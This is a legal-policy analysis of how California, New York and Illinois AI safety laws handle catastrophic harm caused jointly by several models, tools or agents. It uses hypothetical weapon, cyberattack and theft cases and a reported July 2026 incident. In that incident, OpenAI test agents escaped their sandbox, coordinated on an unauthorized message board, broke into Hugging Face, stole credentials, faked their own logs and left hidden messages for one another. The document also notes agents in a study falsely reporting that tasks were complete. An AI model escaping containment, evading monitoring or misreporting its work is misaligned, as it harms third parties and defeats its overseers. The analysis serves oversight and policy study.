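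In a hypothetical case, the terrorist group uses Company A's model to design a toxin, Company B's to solve a production problem and a small firm's chemistry model to check the recipe. It buys its equipment from a supplier that ignores obvious warning signs. The toxin kills 150 people. A and B have trained frontier models and published the right documents, so victims can't recover from them unless they acted intentionally or recklessly. The small firm has no such immunity because it has never trained a frontier model, and neither does the supplier. The victims would be left to sue the small firm and the supplier, which may have the least money. If a court ordered the small firm to pay for the whole loss, A and B could cite their immunity to avoid reimbursing it for their share.

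A could claim the shield without showing that its own model had materially enabled the attack. The definition refers to "a frontier model", so the deaths could count as a critical harm because of B's model, even if A's model contributed less. A developer whose only involvement was through a small, cheap model might try the same argument if it had trained a frontier model for some other purpose. This argument is weaker, because the bill's conditions refer to the release of "the frontier model", which suggests the model involved in the harm.

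In the hospital case, the threshold could have left a careless developer better off legally if more patients had been hurt. With 60 victims, the deaths and injuries would not have been a critical harm, so patients could have sued both A and B for negligence. With 100 victims, the shield could have applied, and patients might have recovered nothing from either.

### The argument over the shield, and how it ended

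OpenAI initially backed SB 3444. A spokesperson said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Supporters of a liability shield could also argue that damages from a single disaster might bankrupt almost any company, and that this fear could keep useful models off the market. That argument supports limiting damages or requiring insurance more strongly than it supports excusing negligence altogether.

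Anthropic opposed SB 3444 and supported SB 3261. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that SB 3444 would have made victims prove intent or recklessness. The law typically ignores the defendant's state of mind when an activity is highly dangerous, she said. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection for meeting a very weak requirement.

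The bill's text supports Weil's complaint. A developer had to follow its safety protocol only "prior to the release" of the model, so it might have kept its immunity if it later stopped the monitoring it had promised, unless stopping was reckless. It could also skip the protocol and the transparency report for a new model if it didn't reasonably foresee any material difference in capabilities or risks between that model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

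In May 2026, OpenAI changed its position on Illinois's SB 3444. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes written testimony in which OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor" in the bill. She said that OpenAI had backed the bill because it helped states move toward common national standards, and that it had been silent on the safe harbor. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315, including its audit requirement. The first version of the RAISE Act had a similar requirement, but legislators removed it because of industry opposition.

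Niedermeyer's explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill. Under SB 3444, developers had to publish a protocol and a report only if they wanted immunity, so without the immunity provision the bill would have done almost nothing. Cunningham had also described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI".

SB 3444 never reached a vote in the full Senate. The last action on the Illinois General Assembly's page for the bill, *SB3444* (2026), is its return to the Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026, the final deadline the Senate had set for it. Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 about six weeks later.

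## How the shared definition treats harm from several models, tools or agents

From January 2027, the same definition of catastrophic risk will be in force in California, New York and Illinois. The definition has no special rule for harm that several companies' models cause together, so each developer has to work out its own part in that harm when it assesses a model or decides whether to report a disaster.

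In the table's six hypothetical cases, Companies A and B are large frontier developers, and more than 50 people die in every case except the thefts.

| Case | Who must assess the risk | Who must report the harm | Words that decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier model directs a small specialized tool | The frontier model's developer | The same company | "expert-level assistance" |
| Two frontier models each supply a needed part | Both developers | Both developers | "materially contribute" |
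| Two frontier models each supply everything needed | Both developers | Both, unless a court requires a but-for cause | "materially contribute" |
| A stranger fine-tunes a released frontier model | The original developer | Probably the original developer | "deployment" and "its frontier models" |
| A small model carries out a frontier model's plan | For a weapon, the frontier model's developer; for a cyberattack, probably nobody | The same | "a frontier model doing" |
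| Agents commit 400 thefts of $3 million each | Probably nobody | Probably nobody | "a single incident" |

### A frontier model directing a smaller tool

Suppose a cult tells an agent running on Company A's model to find a poison that its members could make in a garage. The agent downloads a university's toxin-design program, which took 10^22 operations to train, a ten-thousandth of the legal threshold. It runs the program 900 times, discards the candidates that would need a professional laboratory, and writes instructions for making the best one. The cult uses the instructions to make the poison and kills 65 people with it.

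The university has no duties because it has never trained a frontier model. Company A has to assess this kind of risk and report the deaths once it discovers what happened. Much of an expert's skill lies in choosing the right instrument and knowing which results to discard. Company A's model did both, which counts against any argument that the program supplied all the chemistry and the model merely operated it. The combination exclusion doesn't help Company A either, since it excludes only harm to which the model made no material contribution.

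The answer changes if one of the cult's members is a chemist who runs the program himself and asks A's model only how to fix an installation error. He might never have got the program running without that help, so it could be a but-for cause of the deaths. But ordinary computer support is hard to describe as expert-level help with a weapon. The shared definition can therefore exclude a contribution that was necessary for the harm.

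Company A is likely to spot the danger in advance only if it tests its model with tools like this one. A model that does badly on chemistry questions may do much better when it can run software built to answer them.

### Two models that each supply a needed part

Suppose a terrorist group has a dangerous bacterium but can't grow enough of it or spread it. Company A's model works out how to produce enough, Company B's model works out how to release it, and 200 people die. The definition covers expert help with either the "creation or release" of a weapon. The attack needed both models, so both materially contributed on any reading of the phrase, and both companies must report. Neither can avoid reporting by blaming the other, because the duty to report, unlike damages, doesn't have to be divided between them.

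The companies' duties before the attack are harder to determine. A's testers might find that their model is excellent at helping produce the bacterium but conclude that the risk is small, because a group that can't spread it can't do much with it. Whether that conclusion is reasonable depends on what else the group can get. If B's model is already on sale, A can foresee that someone will use both, but if B releases it eight months later, A's assessment may have been right when A published it.

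### Two models, either of which would have been enough

A chemist asks both companies' models how to make a nerve agent, and each gives him complete and correct instructions. He follows A's instructions, checks them against B's, and kills 80 people.

If "materially contribute" means to contribute more than trivially, A's model clearly did. B's model provided only reassurance, but that could matter a good deal if the chemist was afraid of poisoning himself and wouldn't have started without a second opinion. If he combined steps from both answers, both models contributed in the same way.

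If the phrase requires a but-for cause, each company can argue that the other's model would have been enough for the attack. Neither would then have to report an attack that both models helped with. California's jury instruction avoids this result when two fires would each have burned down the shed, and a California judge could treat the two models' instructions similarly. An Illinois judge who started from the but-for wording in the tanker case would need a similar exception.

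If the chemist never opened B's answer, B's model contributed nothing to the deaths, so B has nothing to report. But before the attack, B's model was just as dangerous as A's, and B had the same duty to assess the risk.

### A stranger's fine-tuned copy

Company A publishes the weights of a frontier model. A small group spends $40,000 fine-tuning a copy on 6,000 stolen laboratory reports, then uses it to make a weapon that kills 55 people. Under California's statute, the group is not a frontier developer because it used far too little computing power, but Company A had to assess the risk because it had deployed the model.

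A's contribution is clearest if the fine-tuning only removed the model's refusals, because the model already had the dangerous knowledge. If the knowledge came from the stolen reports, A supplied the general ability to understand and apply them. That contribution is probably more than trivial, though A could argue that nobody would have foreseen the theft of those particular reports. A's duty to report depends on whether the altered copy is still one of "its frontier models".

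The duties also depend on who does the fine-tuning. Suppose Company B takes A's open model, fine-tunes it for $40,000 and sells it to pharmacies. B is already a frontier developer because of its own models, and the definition covers a frontier developer's deployment of "a frontier model", regardless of who first trained it. B would probably have to assess the risk too, if the fine-tuned copy counts as one of its models. A start-up that did the same fine-tuning would have no such duty in California, but it might in Illinois, which defines frontier developers more loosely.

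### A small model acting on a frontier model's work

Suppose a criminal gets Company A's model to write a program that disables safety controls at a water company. He gives the program to an agent running on a small model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations. The agent works alone for nine days, and 70 people die.

The shared definition covers a cyberattack only if a frontier model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. In this example, the small model carried out the attack, and A's frontier model helped under a person's direction. Probably nobody had to assess this risk or has to report the deaths, even though A's model did the most difficult part. If the criminal had instead asked A's model for expert help with a chemical weapon, A would have had both duties, whatever role the small model played later.

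The attorney general could argue that writing the program was part of the attack. That argument is fairly weak when a person takes the program and decides what to do with it. It is much stronger if the criminal gives A's model a goal and the model then writes the program, starts the small agent and hands it the job with nobody watching. The small model would then be more like the toxin-design program, a tool that the frontier model used.

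People may also disagree about how much human involvement is "meaningful". In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents fail. The agents had email accounts, chat channels and control of their own virtual machines. Most actions that looked autonomous still involved some human oversight, such as someone noticing a failure or restarting a job. If the criminal restarts his agent twice in nine days without making any decisions about the attack, most people would probably say the agent was unsupervised. If he also reads its progress report each morning, the answer is less clear.

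### Four hundred thefts

The last case involves $1.2 billion of stolen money, which exceeds the property threshold if the thefts count as one incident. Hardly anyone would count 400 incidents if an agent used one flaw in a bank's software to empty 400 accounts in a night, or a single incident if 400 customers who had never met each told an agent to rob a different business. Thefts that a single criminal's agent commits over ten months are harder to classify. The removal of "scheme, or course of conduct" from the California bill suggests that these are separate incidents.

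In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested reporting criteria on ten AI incidents and found that SB 53 refers to "a single incident" but has no rule for adding incidents together. In contrast, the European Union requires financial firms to combine related technology incidents that have the same root cause. Under a rule like that, 400 thefts by agents that shared a faulty safeguard might count together even if the thieves were strangers.

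The thefts can still pass the threshold if the agents ran on two companies' models. Suppose agents running on company A's model stole $750 million in 250 of the thefts, and agents running on company B's model stole $450 million in the other 150. If all the thefts were part of one incident, the threshold applies to the whole $1.2 billion, and both companies contributed to it. If each theft was a separate incident, the average loss per incident was $3 million, and neither company comes anywhere near $1 billion.

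The other reporting rules don't fill this gap, because none of the thefts hurt anyone physically and the agents deceived their victims, not their own developers.

### Why separate assessments can miss a shared risk

Suppose an attack has three independent steps, all of which must succeed, and a group without AI has a 0.1 chance of succeeding at each. Companies A, B and C each have a model that raises the chance of success at a different step to 0.9.

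| Models the group uses | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 |
| One | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| Two | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 |
| All three | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 |

Each company that tests its model alone will find that the model raises the chance of success by 0.008. These increases add up to 0.024, but using all three models raises the chance by 0.728, so the companies' assessments leave out about 97% of the added risk even though their calculations are correct. If five groups attempt the attack each year, they would succeed about once every 22 years using one model and more than three times a year using all three.

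Adding up separate assessments can also exaggerate the risk. If all three models help with the same step, and using more than one adds no benefit, the chance of success stays at 0.009. The three assessments still add up to an increase of 0.024, three times the actual increase. A company can't tell which situation it is in without knowing what the other models can do.

The results therefore depend on the baseline, the situation without A's model. A's model raises the chance from 0.001 to 0.009 if the other two models don't exist, and from 0.081 to 0.729 if the group already has them. It multiplies the risk by nine in both cases, but the absolute increase is 81 times larger in the second.

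The acts don't specify a baseline, which gives a developer some freedom to choose one. Arguably, they don't require a comparison, because they refer to a risk that the developer's work with a model "will materially contribute" to deaths. On that reading, A should assess the chance of a successful attack in which its model plays a material part, which is 0.729 if the group is likely to use all three. If A does make a comparison, its baseline should include the other models people can already get when it releases its own. A risk need only be foreseeable, and A can easily foresee the availability of models already on sale.

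A developer that wanted a low figure could choose in each case whether to count other models. It could ignore them when its model complements them, publishing an increase of 0.008, and include them when its model merely duplicates what they do, publishing an increase of zero. The ban on materially misleading statements might stop the worst cases, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

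There is a good argument that the definition already covers joint harm. A model can contribute to harm without acting alone, and the definition doesn't require it to. The combination exclusion would make little sense if harm from combined software were already outside the definition. The definition of "deploy" also includes making a model available for "combination with other software", which suggests legislators expected developers to think about such combinations.

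The assessment rules fit the problem less well. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must describe how it sets thresholds for judging whether "a frontier model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". This wording focuses on one model at a time. The developer must publish a summary of its assessment when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, but not when another developer does. If A releases its model in January, B in March and C in June, A's published figure can still be 0.009 in July.

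Company A's framework has to describe what would trigger an update, and the company could voluntarily include the release of another company's model. It could also ask an outside evaluator to test several models together. But a company that does neither has probably not broken the law, as long as it reviews its framework once a year and follows it. So a company can complete the required assessment without considering the combined attack, even though the definition of catastrophic risk covers it.

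Each company's contribution is much easier to see after an attack. Suppose the group used all three models and succeeded. If A's help never spoils an attack that would otherwise have worked, the chance that the group would have failed without A's model is (0.729 − 0.081) / 0.729, or about 89%. The same is true of B's and C's models. All three companies would struggle to deny that they materially contributed, even though each had honestly estimated the risk at below 1%.

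### Harm that the developer cannot see

A company has to know about an attack before it can report it. Suppose Company A notices in March that a customer has obtained instructions for making a toxin, and closes his account. In April, he asks Company B's model how to spread the toxin. In August, 90 people in another city fall seriously ill. Company A knows about the production method, Company B knows about the questions on spreading the toxin, and doctors know about the patients, but none of them has enough information to see what happened.

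Gomez and colleagues identified this problem in their tests. A developer may see a model help someone with a weapon, or see a thief copy its weights, but not see the harm that follows outside its systems. They also note that under SB 53, deception is the only kind of incident a developer must report without confirmed harm. But the definition they quote for stolen weights is the broader one from the whistleblower provisions, so the gap in developers' own reporting is wider than they suggest.

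California's 24-hour rule for imminent dangers doesn't close the gap either, because it applies only to critical safety incidents. Unless a model has deceived its developer, no such incident occurs until somebody is hurt. When A closes the account in March, it has no duty under the act to warn anyone, even though it has good reason to fear an attack. The rule is more useful once an attack has begun and more people are in danger.

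The reporting deadlines may start on different days in different states. Suppose a newspaper names the toxin in September, and it is the rare one that A's customer asked about. In Illinois, A may have enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, which would start its 72 hours. In California, A might argue that it hasn't discovered an incident until the police confirm where the instructions came from. That argument gets weaker if A deliberately avoids looking. Large developers' frameworks must cover how they identify incidents, so A could promise to check closed accounts against news of attacks and would then have to keep that promise.

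Even complete records of a model's answers may not show what an agent did. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied kept their instructions and memories in files on their own machines and could rewrite them. A company that only supplies the model may never see these files. In several of the study's cases, agents also reported completing a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. If B's agent reports that it deleted an attack program that is still running, and B trusts the report, B may decide that there is no incident.

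California's Office of Emergency Services is the body most likely to connect reports about the same harm. It receives reports from developers and the public, so it might get one from Company A and another from a doctor. It must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. The act lets the office pass developers' reports to other state agencies and the federal government, but doesn't require it to ask Company B whether the same customer had also used its services.

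### Chains with no frontier model in them

In all six cases, at least one model was above the threshold of 10^26 operations. If no model is above it, the definition doesn't apply, however dangerous the models are together. Suppose an agent system uses one model to plan, another to write programs and a third to check them. Each took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, for a total of 1.8 × 10^26. The acts count computing power for each model separately, so the system contains no frontier model. If it attacks a power grid and 300 people die, nobody has to report the attack as a critical safety incident.

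Frontier developers may commonly release models that are not frontier models. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 operations, as its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Some of these models advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Anthropic may well be a frontier developer because of other, larger models, but a Claude model below the threshold would not be a frontier model under any of the three acts.

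That conclusion depends on whether Anthropic counts operations as the acts do. The acts include later training, so a figure for pretraining alone, the first and usually largest stage, would be too low. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes later training and reinforcement learning. Anthropic's method therefore matches the acts' method on this point.

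They could still differ for a model built from an earlier one. Suppose a developer trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations, then updates it twice, using 2 × 10^25 each time. No single round of training exceeds the threshold, but the total for the latest version is 1.1 × 10^26, so it is a frontier model. Anthropic's figure can be used to decide whether a model meets the legal definition only if it includes every round of training behind that model.

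It is also unclear how to count computing power used to prepare for training. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that pretraining once accounted for 90–99% of the total, but developers now rely heavily on distillation, synthetic data and reward models, which regulations often don't count. If a developer spends 5 × 10^25 operations having a large model write textbooks and 6 × 10^25 training a smaller model on them, the total is above the threshold. But the smaller model is probably not a frontier model, because writing textbooks isn't training in the ordinary sense and the developer could reasonably leave it out of its figure.

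If Anthropic's count does match, its smaller models fall outside the framework and reporting duties, though California's whistleblower provisions still cover them. In the bacterium case, if A's model were below the threshold and B's above it, only B would have to report the attack, even though it could not have happened without A's model. If both models were below the threshold, neither company would have to report it.

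Outsiders can't easily tell whether a model is above the 10^26-operation threshold. In the discussion that backslashN started, forum user Vladimir Nesov wrote that he had previously estimated 3 × 10^26 operations for Claude Opus 4 models. After Anthropic's statement, he thought that some of them, probably versions 4.5 to 4.8, were below 10^26. If he is right, two of the six agents in *Agents of Chaos* were not running on a frontier model in the legal sense, because they used Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers could hardly have known this when they chose the model.

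When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definition of a frontier model, SB 53 requires it to consider whether people outside the company can verify that a model is covered. Lowering the computing-power threshold would bring in more models, but some combinations of models will remain outside the acts as long as the acts count computing power one model at a time.

### How tort law deals with several wrongdoers

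Ordinary lawsuits don't depend on the computing threshold, and courts have rules for deciding who pays when there are several wrongdoers. Those rules don't determine what a developer must assess or report under the AI statutes.

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired in another man's direction, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He couldn't prove whose gun it came from. The California Supreme Court held both hunters liable unless one of them could show that he hadn't caused the injury. The same approach might help victims if one of two agents wrote a destructive program, nobody can tell which from the logs, and both developers were careless. Otherwise the victims could lose because they couldn't show that either developer was more likely than not to have caused the harm.

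The AI statutes have no equivalent rule. In California, each company could say that it hasn't discovered an incident involving its own model. In Illinois and New York, even odds might be enough for a "reasonable belief", in which case both would have to report.

The California Supreme Court went further in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). The plaintiff said that a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy had given her cancer, but many companies had made the drug and she couldn't identify which one had made her mother's pills. The court allowed her to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills. New York's highest court adopted a version of this rule in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989), but the Illinois Supreme Court rejected the approach in *Smith v. Eli Lilly*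 (1990).

Market shares would usually be a poor way to divide responsibility for AI harm, because the drug makers in *Sindell* sold the same product and AI companies generally don't. The closest parallel is an open model that a dozen companies offer on their own servers. If a criminal used one of these identical copies and the records showing which one are gone, a California court might make a careless company with 40% of the traffic pay 40% of the damages. That would extend *Sindell* considerably, and the company might answer that criminals don't choose their suppliers in proportion to traffic.

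Victims don't need either rule when they can show what each model did. In the hospital case, each company's carelessness might be a cause of the same injury. The next question is who pays if some defendants have no money.

California makes each defendant responsible for all of a victim's economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, but only for its own share of noneconomic losses, such as pain. New York generally has the same rule for defendants with 50% of the fault or less, while those above 50% can owe all the damages. In Illinois, a defendant with at least 25% of the fault can owe all the damages, while one with less owes all the medical costs but only its own share of the rest. These rules have exceptions, including one in New York for reckless defendants.

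Suppose one patient has $600,000 in medical bills, $400,000 in lost wages and $2 million in noneconomic losses. A jury assigns 20% of the fault to Company A, 60% to Company B and 20% to the contractor. The table shows the most the patient could collect from each company if the other two defendants were bankrupt.

| State | From Company A, 20% at fault | From Company B, 60% at fault |
|---|---|---|
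| California | $1.4 million | $2.2 million |
| New York | $1.4 million | $3 million |
| Illinois | $1.08 million | $3 million |

These rules may protect victims less as more companies contribute to a disaster. If ten companies are each 10% at fault and nine have no money, the patient could collect $1.2 million in California or New York, but only $840,000 in Illinois. In Illinois, a third of the blame is enough to make a company pay for everything. When three companies are at fault, at least one must have that much, but when ten are at fault, there may be no company with enough blame to be made to pay in full.

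## July to September 2026: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident under these laws

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers, apparently without any human telling them to. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, describe it as the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved company from start to finish on their own. The agents ran on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. Of the three acts that share a definition of catastrophic risk, only California's SB 53 was in force at the time.

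### How the agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI wanted to measure how good its models were at hacking, so it switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the company confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the internet was an internal service for fetching software. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods.

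About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work independently communicated through an unauthorized message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, according to Shivam (2026), which draws on investigations by OpenAI and by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Early press reports said three models were involved, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, an article on OpenAI's August technical report, says there were two and that the unreleased model was the main driver.

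The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into the systems of a customer of the technology company Modal Labs, and into a user's account at a service that OpenAI did not name. On July 19, after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

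OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. Covino and colleagues date the escape to around July 9 and the attack to July 11–13. Hugging Face itself stopped the attack and disclosed it on July 16.

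OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the company began investigating its internal breach on July 19. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realized the two breaches were the same incident. It told the public on July 21.

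### The four kinds of critical safety incident

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares these events with the four kinds of incident that a frontier developer must report, and concludes that OpenAI was arguably not required to report anything. Three of the four kinds require actual harm, and the harm was too small or of the wrong type.

Unauthorized access to a model's weights, including theft, counts only if someone dies or is hurt. No one was hurt in this incident, so even if the agents had reached a model's weights inside OpenAI, that access would not have counted.

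The incident comes closer to meeting the definition of harm from a catastrophic risk. Frontier models carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. Either would be enough for the part of the definition that covers the model's conduct, and OpenAI's use of the models plainly contributed to the harm. But the definition also requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, and Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited.

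"Loss of control" would be the natural description of what happened, but that category also requires a death or an injury, though one victim is enough. For example, if the agents had corrupted a model hosted by Hugging Face that a clinic used to calculate drug doses, and the resulting overdose had injured one patient, OpenAI would have had to report the incident. The harm would still have been far below the catastrophic threshold.

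That leaves deception, the only kind of incident that requires no harm. It requires a frontier model to have used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had simply used every available means of solving the task.

By September there was better evidence of deception. Mission Local reports that METR found the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is a very clear way for a model to subvert monitoring. The act refers to "deceptive techniques", which describes a method more than a state of mind. This wording weakens an argument OpenAI could make, that deception requires intent and nobody knows whether a model has intentions.

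The deception must also occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reads the act as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading fits the words better. OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking in a controlled environment, apparently not to find out whether the agents would deceive its staff or attack a real company. If the exclusion covered anything a model did during any test, companies would rarely have to report deception by an unreleased model, because much of what they do with such a model is testing.

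Finally, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think this would be the hardest condition to satisfy. They argue that most improvements in a model's abilities add some risk, and that an incident with little damage is far from mass injury or a billion-dollar loss. Their first point is fair, but the second is less convincing because this category exists for incidents that have not hurt anyone yet.

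The act doesn't specify a baseline for deciding whether a risk has "increased." Suppose a company estimated the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack by its test agents at 1 in 10,000, then revised it to 1 in 500 after an escape like this one. The attorney general could argue that the estimated risk had risen twentyfold. The company could reply that the danger was there all along and the incident only revealed it. The attorney general seems to have the better argument, because an incident can "demonstrate" a risk only by revealing it.

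The case for a duty to report the deception was therefore weak in July and much stronger by September, though still uncertain. Both models belonged to OpenAI, so nobody had to decide which had contributed more, and the result would have been the same if one agent running on one model had done everything.

### The emergency office's answer

California's Office of Emergency Services took the view that OpenAI had no duty to report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold". That is easy to defend for the three kinds of reportable incident that require harm. For the kind that involves deception, the evidence of faked logs was not yet public, because METR's findings came out about two weeks after he spoke.

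The office later told Mission Local that the act does not aim to have AI companies report every cybersecurity incident that affects them. This makes some sense, because a large AI company presumably deals with fraudulent emails and stolen passwords every week, and the office would learn little about AI from reports of each one. But a narrower duty could exclude those incidents and still cover a model that attacks another company, which is a different kind of event from an outsider's attack on an AI company.

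A spokesperson for Governor Newsom added that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats evolve. However, the yearly recommendations the act requires from the Department of Technology concern only which models and developers it covers. Changing the list of reportable incidents would take a new law.

Arnold and Llerena's main criticism is that the act requires a developer to report an incident only if it involved deception and points to greater danger, which is what the state wants the reports to help it find out. Covino and colleagues object on more practical grounds that developers have to submit little more than a summary even when an incident is reportable. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

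Defenders of the narrow duty could point out that OpenAI told the public a day after making the connection, faster than any of the three acts would have required. A short official report might have added nothing. But OpenAI could decide how much to disclose. It let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, which left out the warnings in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem.

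Herbosch (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the European Union's AI Act covered the incident, and OpenAI disclosed it to the European regulators. Those regulators were therefore entitled to a report about a San Francisco company that California, on the emergency office's reading, could not require.

### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Senator Wiener told Mission Local that the incident "would have been covered by SB 1047" because the vetoed bill had several ways to trigger a report. The incident fits two of the bill's four kinds of reportable event.

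Two kinds of incident counted even without deception or injury. The first was a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request. OpenAI had asked the agents to solve hacking problems in a sandbox, and nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI might say that the attack was simply how the agents went about the task, but that reading would exclude almost all misconduct by agents, because they usually misbehave while doing something a person asked for. The second was a critical failure of the controls on a model. A sandbox that lets hundreds of agents out seems a clear example.

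The incident would also have had to increase the risk of a critical harm, which included at least $500 million of damage from a model that commits a serious enough crime with limited human oversight. For roughly two and a half days, agents with stolen credentials were inside Hugging Face's systems without OpenAI's knowledge. OpenAI could argue that the agents were only looking for test answers and that damage on that scale was never likely. But the bill required only an increase in the risk, and the agents could do more harm inside Hugging Face than in a sandbox.

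Wiener is therefore probably right, as long as at least one of the models met SB 1047's thresholds for computing power and cost. He had told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong. The two statements are compatible, but SB 1047's reporting test was clearly wider than SB 53's.

It is less clear whether the wider legal test would have made much difference. If the deadline had been counted from July 20, OpenAI would have had until July 23 to tell the attorney general, two days after it told the public. An earlier report would have been more valuable. If the June 27 alert had counted as a critical failure of controls, the deadline would have been June 30, 11 days before the attack. But the staff who reviewed that alert didn't think it was serious enough to stop the test, so they probably wouldn't have concluded that it raised the risk of a disaster.

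Nathan Calvin, who had worked on the bill for one of its sponsors, went further than Wiener. He told Mission Local that SB 1047 could have begun to introduce mandatory audits and required companies to take additional measures against losing control of their models. The audits might have helped if an auditor had noticed how OpenAI was handling its alerts. The bill's ban on using an unreasonably dangerous model is a weaker example because it exempted training and reasonable evaluation, so the state would have had to argue that testing models' hacking abilities with their filters off in an insecure sandbox was not reasonable. The bill also required companies to be able to shut their models down, but that is of little use if a company doesn't know its agents have escaped.

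### The same attack with more damage or a second developer

If the agents had also destroyed data, at a cost of $1.1 billion to Hugging Face and its users, the incident would have met the size threshold in SB 53. OpenAI would then probably have had to report it by August 4, 15 days after it realized what had happened. If the losses only became clear later, OpenAI could argue that the 15 days started later too.

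OpenAI's best argument against reporting would be that nobody could have foreseen the attack, since a catastrophic risk has to be foreseeable. Arnold and Llerena find it hard to imagine that the company expected its agents to escape and carry out such a sophisticated plan. But the general danger was not a surprise, because OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet in May, and Axios reports that some training runs had rewarded models for exploiting their environment.

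The type of loss would also matter. Deleted data is lost property, but a fall in a company's value is not. Copied code is harder to classify, because Hugging Face still had its four repositories after the agents downloaded them. If the agents had copied secrets worth $1.1 billion, OpenAI could argue that no property had been damaged or lost.

The losses might also be split between two victims, with $700 million at Hugging Face and $400 million at the Modal customer. OpenAI could argue that these were two incidents, each below the threshold. The attorney general could answer that both losses arose from a single incident, the agents' evasion of OpenAI's control. That argument is stronger here than it would be if an agent had committed separate thefts while remaining under its user's control.

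The table shows who would have had to report under SB 53 if GPT-5.6 Sol had belonged to Company B, another frontier developer, and OpenAI had been testing it alongside its own unreleased model.

| Damage | Whose models | OpenAI | Company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | Both OpenAI's | Only if the deception test is met | Not involved |
| $1.1 billion | Both OpenAI's | Yes | Not involved |
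| As it happened | One from each company | Only if its own model meets the deception test | Probably not |
| $1.1 billion | One from each company | Yes | Yes, if its model materially contributed |

Given the damage that actually occurred, the involvement of a second developer's model would have made it even less likely that anyone had to report the incident. The deception category covers a model that subverts the controls or monitoring of "its frontier developer". If B's model had faked the logs, it would have deceived OpenAI, which was only its user. OpenAI would have had to report only if its own model had joined in, and B could argue that nobody had subverted B's monitoring. Two companies could therefore run each other's models and not have to report deception that they would have to report if each ran its own.

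Nobody needed to know how much GPT-5.6 Sol contributed to the real incident, but if the damage had been $1.1 billion, the companies would have had to work out each model's contribution. If GPT-5.6 Sol had been B's model, B would have wanted to show that its part was trivial. Axios's report that the unreleased model was the main driver would have helped, but a model can play the smaller part and still contribute materially. The best evidence would have been OpenAI's logs, but the agents had faked some of them, and SB 53 doesn't require OpenAI to share its logs with B.

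According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604*, the agents also tried to use a separate AI model to get past a test that distinguishes humans from robots, though some of the actions they attempted may not have succeeded. If this attempt failed, the separate model contributed nothing to the harm. If it had succeeded and the attack had depended on it, the model's developer might have contributed materially to a disaster by providing an ordinary service, such as reading distorted letters. The developer would have had to report only if it was a frontier developer and the model was one of its frontier models.

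### Similar incidents and the California lawsuit

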